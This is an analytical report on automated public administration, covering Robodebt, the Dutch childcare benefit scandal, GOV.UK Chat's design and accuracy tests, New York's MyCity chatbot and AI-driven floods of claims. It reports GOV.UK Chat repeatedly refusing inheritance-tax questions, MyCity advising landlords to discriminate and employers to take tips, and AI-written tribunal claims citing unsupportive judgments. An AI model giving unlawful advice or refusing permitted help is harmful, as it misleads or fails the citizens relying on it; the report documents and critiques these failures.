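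### The check that disappeared

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. An officer contacted the recipient first and then, if necessary, the employer, according to the inquiry's findings as reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The employer could say which fortnights the person had worked, and that information would have cleared the casual worker in the example.

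This check was slow, and staff could investigate only a small share of the mismatches, so they must have missed some real overpayments. Robodebt removed the call to the employer and left the recipient to find the evidence. By late 2016 the agency was sending about as many letters each week as the number of cases its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

The website came after the decision to rely on averaging. Services Australia lists the first version of the scheme, in 2015, as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG is Australia's system for deducting tax from wages). Staff still worked on the cases, but their instructions allowed them to average income without first asking the employer. Officials had sometimes averaged income as a last resort before 2015, which later helped the government present the method as nothing new.

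### Who warned the government

Some officials objected before the scheme began. Macdonald (2023) reported in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, was concerned in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not comply with the law on calculating income. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 nevertheless said that it needed no new legislation.

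Front-line officials also objected. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, told the inquiry that she had written to the head of her department in early 2017 to warn that the department was charging people money they did not owe. The scheme continued. Other public servants told the inquiry they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and Macdonald notes that some left the public service.

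Many people who appealed won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly ruled against averaging. But each ruling cancelled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and because the department did not appeal, no higher court had to settle the question for everyone else.

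In 2018 an outside law firm concluded in a draft that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version. Deanna Amato, a recipient, later challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid office. The scheme ended only after the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt had no legal basis.

The warnings failed because the people who gave them could not stop the scheme. The department could leave a lawyer's advice in draft, and a compliance officer could only complain to the managers responsible for the policy. Ministers had also introduced Robodebt as a budget measure, so stopping it meant giving up savings the government had already counted.

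To address several of these failures, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, and that senior officials be told about tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions. It also recommended publishing such rulings, consulting front-line staff about new programmes and making senior managers spend time in front-line roles.

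### What people lost and got back

The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her report criticised the formula and much else, including the scheme's rushed introduction, the use of private debt collectors and the treatment of people who complained. Mothers told the inquiry about sons who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

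The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The figure of more than 400,000 includes people who received a debt but had not paid it. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement on the report, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a higher number, more than 500,000 victims. In it, the Prime Minister also blames ministers of the rival Liberal Party for ignoring warnings, and the evidence given to the inquiry largely supports this criticism.

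In 2020 the government reduced all averaged debts to zero and settled a class action, and then prime minister Scott Morrison apologised, according to an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024). Press reports valued the settlement at A$1.2 billion, of which A$112 million was compensation and the rest was refunds and cancelled debts. The government later agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, according to Policy Options, bringing total compensation to A$587 million. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that in September 2026 the government was preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests for about 125,000 people. Without the exemption, the payments could have reduced people's benefits.

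Examining the conduct of individual officials and politicians took longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report on six people whom the inquiry had referred to it in March 2026, more than a decade after the pilot (NACC, 2026). The commission had decided against public hearings.

### Australia's rules on automated decisions since the inquiry

The inquiry made 56 numbered recommendations, and the government accepted all of them at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Two concerned automated decisions in general. In one, the inquiry asked the government to consider a common legal framework under which people could have a decision reviewed, agencies would explain in plain language how their systems worked, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. In the other, it proposed a body to monitor and audit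 automated decisions.

More than three years later, Australia has neither. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

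The rules for drafting new laws are already stricter. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. It adds that Senate committees will check whether a bill would let software apply fixed criteria where an official should consider each case on its merits. A similar check in 2015 might have exposed the legal problem with Robodebt. But the guidance is for officials preparing bills, so it is of little use to someone who receives a wrong debt.

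Automation has also spread to decisions that need more judgment. According to a summary of Barlow's report, *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, a bill to reform disability insurance would let computers make decisions that involve discretion as well as calculations, which is believed to be a first for Australia. The bill passed in August 2026 amid a dispute over automation that *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) compared to Robodebt.

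There is a similar dispute over care for older people. Since November 2025 a computer tool has classified how much help they need, and by July 2026 the department had received 834 requests to review its results (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). According to a critical article in The New Daily (2026), a reviewer who disagrees with the result can only order a new assessment, after which the tool decides again. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but by July the lower house had not.

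In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties for unemployed people, more than two years after it began suspending them because of computer errors and failures to follow the law. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that the department had promised software changes and better training, but that advocates said it had not shown that it had fixed the problem.

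Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 to put the two recommendations into law. It would generally prohibit automating discretionary judgments and require agencies to assess risks and explain decisions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still developing its own safeguards, according to an article on Chaney's own website (2026).

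### The Dutch benefit: all or nothing

In the Netherlands, working parents can get a benefit towards the cost of childcare, but they have to pay part of the bill themselves. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. For years the authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any of the benefit for that year.

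In a hypothetical case, a family has a childcare bill of €15,000. The benefit covers 80 percent, or €12,000, and the parents owe the other €3,000, but they have proof of paying only €2,800. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the missing €200 means they must repay the whole €12,000. If the benefit instead covered 80 percent of the €14,800 they can prove, they would keep €11,840 and repay €160.

The tax authority argued that the law left it no choice, and the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this view for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that parents could keep the part of the benefit that matched the costs they had proved. The legislation had not changed, so the milder reading had probably been available all along. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal blamed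 parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned a month later.

Some debts were much larger than in the example. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) describes a mother who had received the benefit for eleven years. Over eight of those years, the state reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000, and she lost her home twice. The court that decided her case in November 2026 called it exceptional even for this scandal.

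### A risk score without reasons

From 2013 the tax authority used a computer model to choose which applications to check. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of this indicator from 2016 to 2018 was discriminatory.

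The model influenced who had to prove that they owed nothing, although it did not itself determine who owed money. Suppose one file in five contains a small mistake, whether or not the applicant is Dutch. If officials open 100 files from foreign citizens and 20 from Dutch citizens, they will find about 20 mistakes in the first group and 4 in the second. Under the all-or-nothing rule, foreign citizens receive five times as many ruinous debts for the same behaviour. If unopened files are counted as correct, a model trained on these results would also treat foreign citizenship as a predictor of mistakes.

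According to Amnesty, officials did not know why the model had flagged the files they reviewed. An official who knew that the reasons were a low income and a foreign passport could have concluded that neither was evidence of fraud. But officials had only a high score, which gave them reason to suspect that something was wrong. Policy Options argues that people tend to treat computer output as authoritative, and do so more when they have too much work to check it.

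However, officials also discriminated without using the model. According to the Data Protection Authority, after a tip about possible fraud by 120 to 150 Ghanaians, the tax authority searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for the benefit, about 6,000 people. The families whose complaints exposed the scandal came to officials' attention because a special anti-fraud team suspected the childminding agency they used. In 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of about 300 of the agency's customers without first examining each family's case.

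To decide who deserves compensation, the state now looks for five signs of biased treatment. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the finance ministry, lists them:

- stopping the benefit without an individual assessment
- demanding too many documents
- conducting a zero-tolerance investigation
- failing to ask for information that was missing
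- refusing or cutting the benefit for the slightest irregularity

An official could have done all of these things with a paper file.

### The lawyer whose memo went unheeded

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, examined the case of the childminding agency's customers and wrote in a memo that the authority had treated the parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman also criticised how the authority had treated these parents and recommended compensation, but most of them waited years longer for it. Parliament did not see Palmen's memo until the inquiry in 2020.

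Palmen is now the minister responsible for compensating the victims. Like the officials she criticised, she has to decide tens of thousands of cases with incomplete records.

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a record of the minister's answers to parliament that March. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion, including debt relief and administration.

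This work relied heavily on people rather than software, and it was slow. A quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims. Parents who waited too long for a decision could go to court. Judges ordered the compensation office to decide by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the deadline 14,083 times, almost four in five. The Council of State ruled in June 2026 that the fines for missing these deadlines were no longer an effective incentive.

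The office may also have been too generous. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (June 2026) summarised an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. It also reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. In her July letter, Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the authority stopped because they had supposedly not replied to its letters. Records found later show that it sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent answered. Parents can keep the money, and Palmen refuses to repeat the assessments, so no one can say with confidence how many of the payments were mistakes.

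Many parents can also claim for further damage, such as lost income or a lost home. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026. The government wants to finish these cases by the end of 2027. Parents can describe their losses on a website and may receive an offer within a month, or they can tell their story to a foundation, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The foundation settles about 300 claims a month but needs to settle at least 675 to meet the target. Many of these parents apparently think talking to a person is worth the wait, though some may just distrust another government website.

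Even a large payment may not repair the damage. The mother who lost her home twice got back almost €200,000 and had to use all of it to pay her debts. Her three children sued separately. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards them too, because it could have foreseen the effect of such large debts on the family. The ruling does not automatically apply to other children. The following week, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

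### Software, law or political pressure

Automation explains much of the scale of the Australian scandal. If officials had averaged incomes by hand at the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, they would have reached at most 90,000 people in four and a half years, instead of more than 400,000. But the debts they calculated would have been just as unreliable. If the computer had only found mismatches, and an officer had obtained payslips before demanding any money, the scheme would have produced far fewer false debts.

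Software mattered less in the Dutch case. The risk model helps explain who was harmed, but the harm was so severe because of how the law was interpreted. Without the model, the tax authority would probably have checked fewer foreign citizens, but anyone with a missing receipt could still have lost a year's benefit, and the anti-fraud team could still have stopped benefits for a childminder's customers. Without the all-or-nothing rule, the family in the example would have owed €160.

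The legal failures also differed. The Australian government broke a law that required the right calculation, while the Dutch tax authority followed an interpretation that the highest court had approved. A lawyer checking whether each agency was obeying the courts would have found the problem much sooner in Australia than in the Netherlands.

Both agencies were under political pressure. Australian ministers wanted to reduce welfare spending. In 2013 Dutch politicians demanded tougher action after news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, and the government expected some of its anti-fraud work to pay for itself. A government can legitimately want wrongly paid benefits back. The pressure did harm because both agencies could demand money without establishing how much the person owed, and because senior officials had reasons not to listen when their own staff warned them about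 this.

### Would honest officials have stopped it?

The case for front-line discretion is strong in Australia. Officers already knew how to find out when someone had earned the money, and one call to an employer would have shown that many of the debts were false. Some officers saw that the debts were wrong and said so. If officers had been required to satisfy themselves that a debt was real before sending it, and had been given time to check, they would have prevented much of the harm, though they would also have recovered less money and taken longer to do it.

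However, staff worked on the first version of Robodebt, and the government only had to change their instructions to get them to raise debts based on averaged income. Taylor had the knowledge and courage to object, but no authority to cancel the policy. An honest officer who quietly telephoned employers anyway could have protected only the people in her own files.

Dutch officials could have helped many parents by asking for a missing receipt or rejecting an unsupported suspicion. But officials also used their discretion to choose whom to investigate by nationality and to treat a childminder's customers as suspects. Those who wanted to be lenient believed that the law prevented them from reducing the debt in proportion to the mistake, and the highest court agreed. European law grants a right to have a person review a decision in some circumstances, but this would have helped these parents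 little, because a person had often reviewed the decision already.

Honest officials would probably have stopped most of Robodebt if they had kept the power to refuse a debt without evidence. In the Netherlands, they could have spared some families a wrongful investigation, but the largest debts would probably have continued until someone changed the all-or-nothing rule. Palmen acted as one would hope an honest official would, and the Council of State still took another two and a half years to abandon that rule.

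## GOV.UK Chat and citizens' own AI assistants

GOV.UK Chat, the AI assistant that the British government put into its official phone app in 2026, only answers questions, whereas Robodebt sent people demands for money. A wrong answer does harm when someone believes it and then misses a deadline or never applies. Other people ask ChatGPT or another commercial assistant. Some also have it write their applications, complaints and court claims, which officials have to read.

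### How it answers a question

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team that runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. The current version uses Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how it works, and an official transparency record from the 2025 app test adds detail.

Suppose a woman tells GOV.UK Chat that she has just had a baby and asks how the government can help. A filter first rejects the question if it finds a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then sorts the question by type. It can return a greeting, ask for clarification, or turn down a request for advice and suggest where else to look. Her question is about government services, so the software searches about 100,000 pages of GOV.UK, split into some 700,000 passages, for text close to it in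 meaning.

The language model gets the best passages and instructions to answer only from them and cite the pages. A second check looks for advice, a bad tone or poor quality before the woman sees anything. If the answer passes, she gets it with links to the pages and a reminder to check them.

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. It makes the model less likely to invent answers, because it has the relevant text to work from. But the search can miss the right page, and the model can leave out an exception. The guidance itself is also sometimes oversimplified or inaccurate, according to *Finding tax information on GOV.UK*, a guide from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group.

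GOV.UK Chat makes no decisions and does not help officials make them. The transparency record therefore lists no way to appeal.

### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service ran two pilots before the launch. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions on a test version of the app over four weeks. According to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent, and the tool answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average.

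If both rates apply to the same questions, out of 100 in-scope questions the tool answers about 79 accurately (88 × 0.9), answers 9 inaccurately or incompletely, and does not answer 12. The 12 people without an answer lose a little time but know they have to look elsewhere, while the 9 with an inaccurate or incomplete answer may not realise anything is wrong.

GDS assessed its own product, using subject experts and automated tools to score the answers. Its standard was strict in one respect, since an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers answered part of the question correctly. But the 90 percent figure does not show how many errors were missing details and how many were mistakes that would make someone lose a benefit.

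The evidence on satisfaction is much thinner, because only 45 people responded to the survey after the app pilot. Of these, 73 percent (about 33 people) found the tool useful and 64 percent were satisfied with it. Even if the respondents were typical of the 641 testers, the true share who found it useful could be anywhere from about 60 to 86 percent.

GDS's earlier research found the tool faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, and about as good as the site's search box. The methods GDS lists for the two pilots did not include asking helpline staff the same questions, so the results do not show whether a phone call would have produced more or fewer wrong answers.

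### Tests by outsiders

LITRG put common tax questions to the chatbot in May 2026, soon after the launch. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) reports that accuracy seemed to be below 90 percent, though the sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The chatbot answered one question well, saying that £5,000 of bank interest did not by itself require a tax return but that other circumstances might. It also said, wrongly, that a person who gives a house to a sister owes no capital gains tax. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

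A third answer was misleading. LITRG asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the winter fuel payment, and the chatbot began by answering no. The £35,000 limit applies to total income, so a pensioner who also received £3,000 in rent would be over it. The chatbot then suggested checking the limit, but a hurried reader might have stopped at the first line.

A good official would have asked about other income. *BIM00520*, a page in the staff manual of HMRC, the British tax authority, tells officials to find out as much as possible before advising, because people leave out facts without knowing that they matter. Officials evidently don't always do this, since the same page mentions that a small number of claims about misleading advice reach the Ombudsman every year.

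When the consumer group Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the chatbot refused several times to answer, even after Which? reworded the question. HMRC's manual also forbids staff to advise people on how to arrange their affairs, so someone who phoned might not have got an answer either. On rental income, the chatbot correctly explained the £1,000 tax-free allowance but did not mention that a landlord has to choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses.

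### The launch in the app

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made GOV.UK Chat available to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by then, and the tool was performing as well as it had in the pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users that week (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so only about 1.4 percent had tried the tool.

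The government hopes GOV.UK Chat will answer far more questions than the roughly 300 a day it received during its quiet start. Its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, cited research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, and HMRC alone takes about 100,000 calls a day. Use has probably grown since the start, but *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), an August update from the Government Digital Service, gives no new figures. It still calls the tool experimental, and the team was working on help for people who don't know how to ask a first question.

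The chatbot needs a phone with at least iOS 16 or Android 10. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* says this means an iPhone 8 or newer, or an Android phone from about 2019. Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* raised the fear that people who cannot afford a newer phone would miss out. Users need an email address to create an account, but they don't have to prove their identity. GDS planned to start tests later in 2026 of ways to offer the tool on the website.

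The chatbot is also harder to use with assistive technology. According to the Government Digital Service's *Accessibility statement for the GOV.UK app* (2026), Android users who navigate with an external keyboard cannot select individual links in the chatbot's answers. Those links are the main protection against a wrong answer, so these users are told to check answers, like everyone else, but cannot easily do so. In long answers, the passage a screen reader is reading aloud can also be hidden from view. GDS aimed to fix the keyboard problem by September 2026, after an earlier target of June. It has no immediate plans to fix the screen-reader problem.

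These limits matter much less because the chatbot has not replaced an existing service. Albania closed its counters and Indiana took away caseworkers, whereas Britain has kept the website and promised to keep the helplines. Someone with an old phone is no worse off, unless the government later cuts helpline staff because it expects the chatbot to take their calls.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

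Suppose a man asks whether he will owe tax if he gives a house to his sister. He gets the same wrong answer that LITRG got, gives her the house and pays no tax. Two years later HMRC demands £9,000 in tax and a £2,000 penalty.

He will almost certainly have to pay the £9,000. Which? explains that, under current government practice, HMRC may be bound by its own wrong advice only if it was reasonable to rely on that advice and collecting the tax would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did and whether he would be left worse off.

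The man has a better chance of escaping the penalty, because a tribunal can cancel one if the taxpayer has a reasonable excuse. *Are we mad?*, an article by the accountancy firm BKL, gives the example of a taxpayer who asks an HMRC officer with all the relevant facts and is told unequivocally that he need do nothing. But the man asked a chatbot rather than an officer, and it had only the information he typed. Which? thinks an AI error is unlikely to overturn a penalty, because the app repeatedly tells users to check the official guidance.

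GDS's terms for GOV.UK Chat also make users responsible for checking the accuracy of its answers. The terms for the whole app exclude liability for lost salary and benefits, even where negligence caused the loss, as far as the law permits. The law may not permit all of this exclusion, and it is uncertain how a court would treat a government chatbot's answer.

People who rely on officials can lose too. BKL describes a taxpayer, Kirkman, who said HMRC had advised him by telephone but lost his case because he could not give the date of the call. Written advice is much better evidence. According to AB magazine's *Specific advice overrides guidelines*, the jewellery business Treasures of Brazil won its case after HMRC wrote that it should wait for its registration before charging customers value added tax.

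A chatbot's answer is also in writing, which can help citizens only if the record lasts until they need it. The app keeps a user's conversations for 90 days and GDS keeps its logs for 12 months, so both would be gone by the time the man got HMRC's letter about the house. LITRG advises people to take screenshots.

Someone who never claims a benefit because of a wrong answer is in an even weaker position, since she has no decision to appeal. If she discovers the mistake, she can complain, but she would have to show what she asked and what she read.

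The government could accept more of this risk at modest cost, for example by waiving penalties for anyone who saved a clear answer to a question that included the relevant facts. Who bears the risk will matter more if GOV.UK Chat starts to act for people. If an agent had filled in the man's tax return and left out the house, a reminder to check the links would be a poor defence. The Government Digital Service (GDS) is experimenting with such agents, according to its *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), and also wants the chatbot to be able to pass users to a department's own advisers.

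### New York's business chatbot

New York City prepared far less before releasing its MyCity chatbot in 2023. The chatbot, which used Microsoft's technology, was meant to help small business owners understand local rules. In 2024 the news sites The Markup and THE CITY found that it was telling people to break them. It advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*.

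Most of the people at risk from these answers had not asked the questions, and disclaimers cannot protect people who never see them. A business owner who followed the advice might have been fined, but a waiter would have lost his tips and a family might have lost a flat without knowing that a city chatbot was involved.

The city kept the chatbot online but changed its warning. The old warning said the bot might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that the new one called it "a beta product" and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The tool's purpose, however, was to explain the law to businesses. Kevin Kim, the official in charge of small business services, had earlier discussed a lawsuit over an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about refunds.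 "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

In December 2025 the city's auditors reported that the chatbot still gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The city had spent more than four years and $100 million on the wider MyCity project with little to show for it, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). A month later the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and decided to end it. Building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

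Nobody has put the same questions to both chatbots, and the journalists in New York did not publish an error rate that could be compared with GDS's 90 percent figure. The clearest difference is that GDS spent more than two years testing its chatbot on limited groups and measuring errors before opening it to every app user, while New York opened its chatbot to the public and learned about serious errors from reporters. Both governments rely on warnings for the errors that remain, but New York used a warning instead of fixing the errors.

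### Citizens who bring their own assistant

Many people will never open a government chatbot because they already use a commercial one. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, whose study of the effects on government is discussed below, cite an estimate that about 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini are for help dealing with government. GDS has noticed more visits to GOV.UK from ChatGPT and similar services, according to Government Transformation's *New data reveals growth in GOV.UK website and app use*.

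The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested how well such models answer questions about public services. It generated more than 22,000 questions and compared the models' answers with GOV.UK. The models were generally accurate, but some answers were badly wrong. One model wrongly answered that a parent needs a court order to add a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Another answered that a pregnant woman could get a maternity grant in Scotland that is not available there. The models were less accurate when the researchers made them answer more briefly. Several of the models were small or already old, so the best assistants of late 2026 probably do better. GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government.

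A commercial assistant will draft an appeal or discuss how to reduce inheritance tax, which GOV.UK Chat refuses to do. That kind of help would have been valuable to many claimants in Australia and Indiana who might have won their cases but had to work out the rules and write to the agency on their own.

An AI-written draft can also be worthless. Tax Insider's *Using AI for HMRC disputes* describes a taxpayer who used AI to write his tribunal case. The judgments he cited did not support his arguments, and he lost. The tribunal's advice to others included asking the assistant for the weaknesses of their case as well.

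### Eighty-four possible floods

When writing a claim takes almost no effort, agencies may receive more claims than they can handle. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use the term "agentic flooding" for an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that seriously strains a service. They found 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions.

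Researchers used a language model to search 12 countries for public services, from benefits and courts to planning consultations, where AI may have changed demand. The search produced 2,288 candidates. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other credible source who attributed the change to AI. A person checked each case before including it. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of the 84 included cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

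Caseloads at some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose by 55 percent in 2025, and the courts attributed most of the increase to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefits with medical certificates forged with AI. In most cases, ordinary people acting in good faith used a language model to write the text and then submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues saw no clear sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own.

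In an example from RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood*, supporters of a go-kart track used AI to help send 3,682 submissions to a council. The operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read all 345,000 words. At an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, one person could get through them in about 24 hours of reading, so the 45-day figure must either include a lot of other work or be exaggerated.

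The study cannot show how common floods are or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 of the cases include figures over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues point out that, under any other explanation, many officials in different countries and services must have made the same mistake independently. But the officials may not be fully independent, because they have read the same news, and an overloaded agency may find it easier to blame AI than its own delays or bad decisions. On the other hand, the method misses any surge that nobody has publicly linked to AI, which is especially likely with short online forms, where AI-written answers look like anyone else's.

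A surge in work is a sign that access has improved if AI is letting people with good claims overcome the paperwork. In the German cases, claimants contest refusals more often because it has become easy, but there is no evidence that they win more often. Even if the share who win stayed the same, more people would get money that an agency had wrongly refused.

### What a fee keeps out

The damage so far is moderate, and Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most floods. They worry more about how governments will do it. Hiring staff or redesigning a service takes years, while an agency can quickly introduce a fee, demand proof of identity or require people to come in person. These measures work, but they deter poor and vulnerable people most. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions from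 certain internet addresses during a consultation.

In a hypothetical appeals office, AI doubles the number of appeals, and some of the new ones are from people with good cases. The office then charges a fee that deters half of all appellants, whether or not their case is good, so some people with good cases don't appeal.

| | Appeals a month | Well-founded appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 400 |
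| With AI, no fee | 2,000 | 600 |
| With AI and a fee | 1,000 | 300 |

100 fewer people with good cases now appeal than before anyone used AI, but the office may still regard the fee as a success because the queue is back to its old length. If the office refunded winners, the fee would deter weak appeals more than strong ones, though people would still need the money upfront.

Identity checks have a more mixed effect. They exclude people who lack valid documents or the skill to use a digital login. But they also let an agency limit how many requests one person can make, which stops a campaigner from filing thousands. The agency can also fill in details it already holds, making honest claims easier. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend building digital identity into the most exposed services before a surge in requests. They also recommend checking which services are vulnerable and which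 responses are legal. Identity checks would do little about the invented appeals office, where each of the 2,000 people appeals only once, or about a single letter of 4,000 pages.

Agencies can also use AI to read AI-written submissions. They had introduced such tools in 21 of the 84 cases, mostly for single steps such as sorting comments. A more thorough solution, which TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* suggests for some benefits, is to pay people without requiring an application, so that there are no applications to flood the agency. Like automatic renewal in Medicaid, this works only where the state's records show who qualifies.

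None of this solves the problem of paying for higher take-up. Britain's benefits department bases its budgets on past take-up. If a budget assumes that 65 of every 100 entitled people will claim, and assistants raise the number to 90, the benefit costs 38 percent more than budgeted, even if every claim is valid. In its press release for GOV.UK Chat, the government promises to help retired people claim what they are owed, so the chatbot will also increase spending if it succeeds.

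## Two randomised trials of AI help for benefits staff

GOV.UK Chat answers citizens directly, but an agency can instead give AI to its staff, so that a person still advises the claimant or decides the claim. Two American research teams tested this in randomised trials published in March 2026. In Los Angeles, AI suggestions made caseworkers much more accurate on average, but wrong suggestions caused mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. In Colorado, officials liked the AI tool, but it made no measurable difference to the average speed or quality of their work.

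### How often staff err without AI

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, introduce the Colorado trial with stronger claims about human work than their cited sources support. They write that 44 percent of food stamp denials are incorrect, that error rates in federal workers' compensation are between 20 and 40 percent, and that a claimant's result may depend more on who handles the case than on its facts.

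The 44 percent error rate that the USDA Food and Nutrition Service reported for 2022 covers more than wrong decisions. According to its *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, a denial, termination or suspension counts as an error if the decision was wrong, if the notice was unclear or late, or if staff did not follow the right procedure. In 2023 the combined rate was 44.5 percent, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17 percent of cases. A bad notice can still do harm, as in Indiana, where claimants' letters did not specify which document was missing.

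One wrong decision in six is a poor record, and that figure leaves some people out. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation, points out that if an applicant cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state can refuse the claim and the refusal counts as correct. FRAC also mistakenly treats the whole 2024 rate of 43.81 percent as wrongful denials, as Magesh and colleagues do.

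The workers' compensation figure goes back to a 2008 report by the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. According to Government Executive's *GAO* (2008), an internal audit had found that employees miscalculated 14 percent of sampled payments and did not record a justification for another 14 percent. Some of the payments without a recorded justification may have been correct.

One of the two sources for the claim about who handles the case is a study of food inspectors, *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017). Pairs of inspectors in and around Seattle visited the same businesses, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. According to Stanford Law School, they could disagree 60 percent of the time even when they observed identical conditions. This is good evidence that officials apply the same rules differently, but benefits staff may disagree more or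 less often than inspectors.

### Los Angeles: suggestions of known accuracy

The Los Angeles trial involved caseworkers at nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. They advise claimants but do not decide claims, so a claimant who gets a wrong answer from them, as from a chatbot, may have no decision to appeal.

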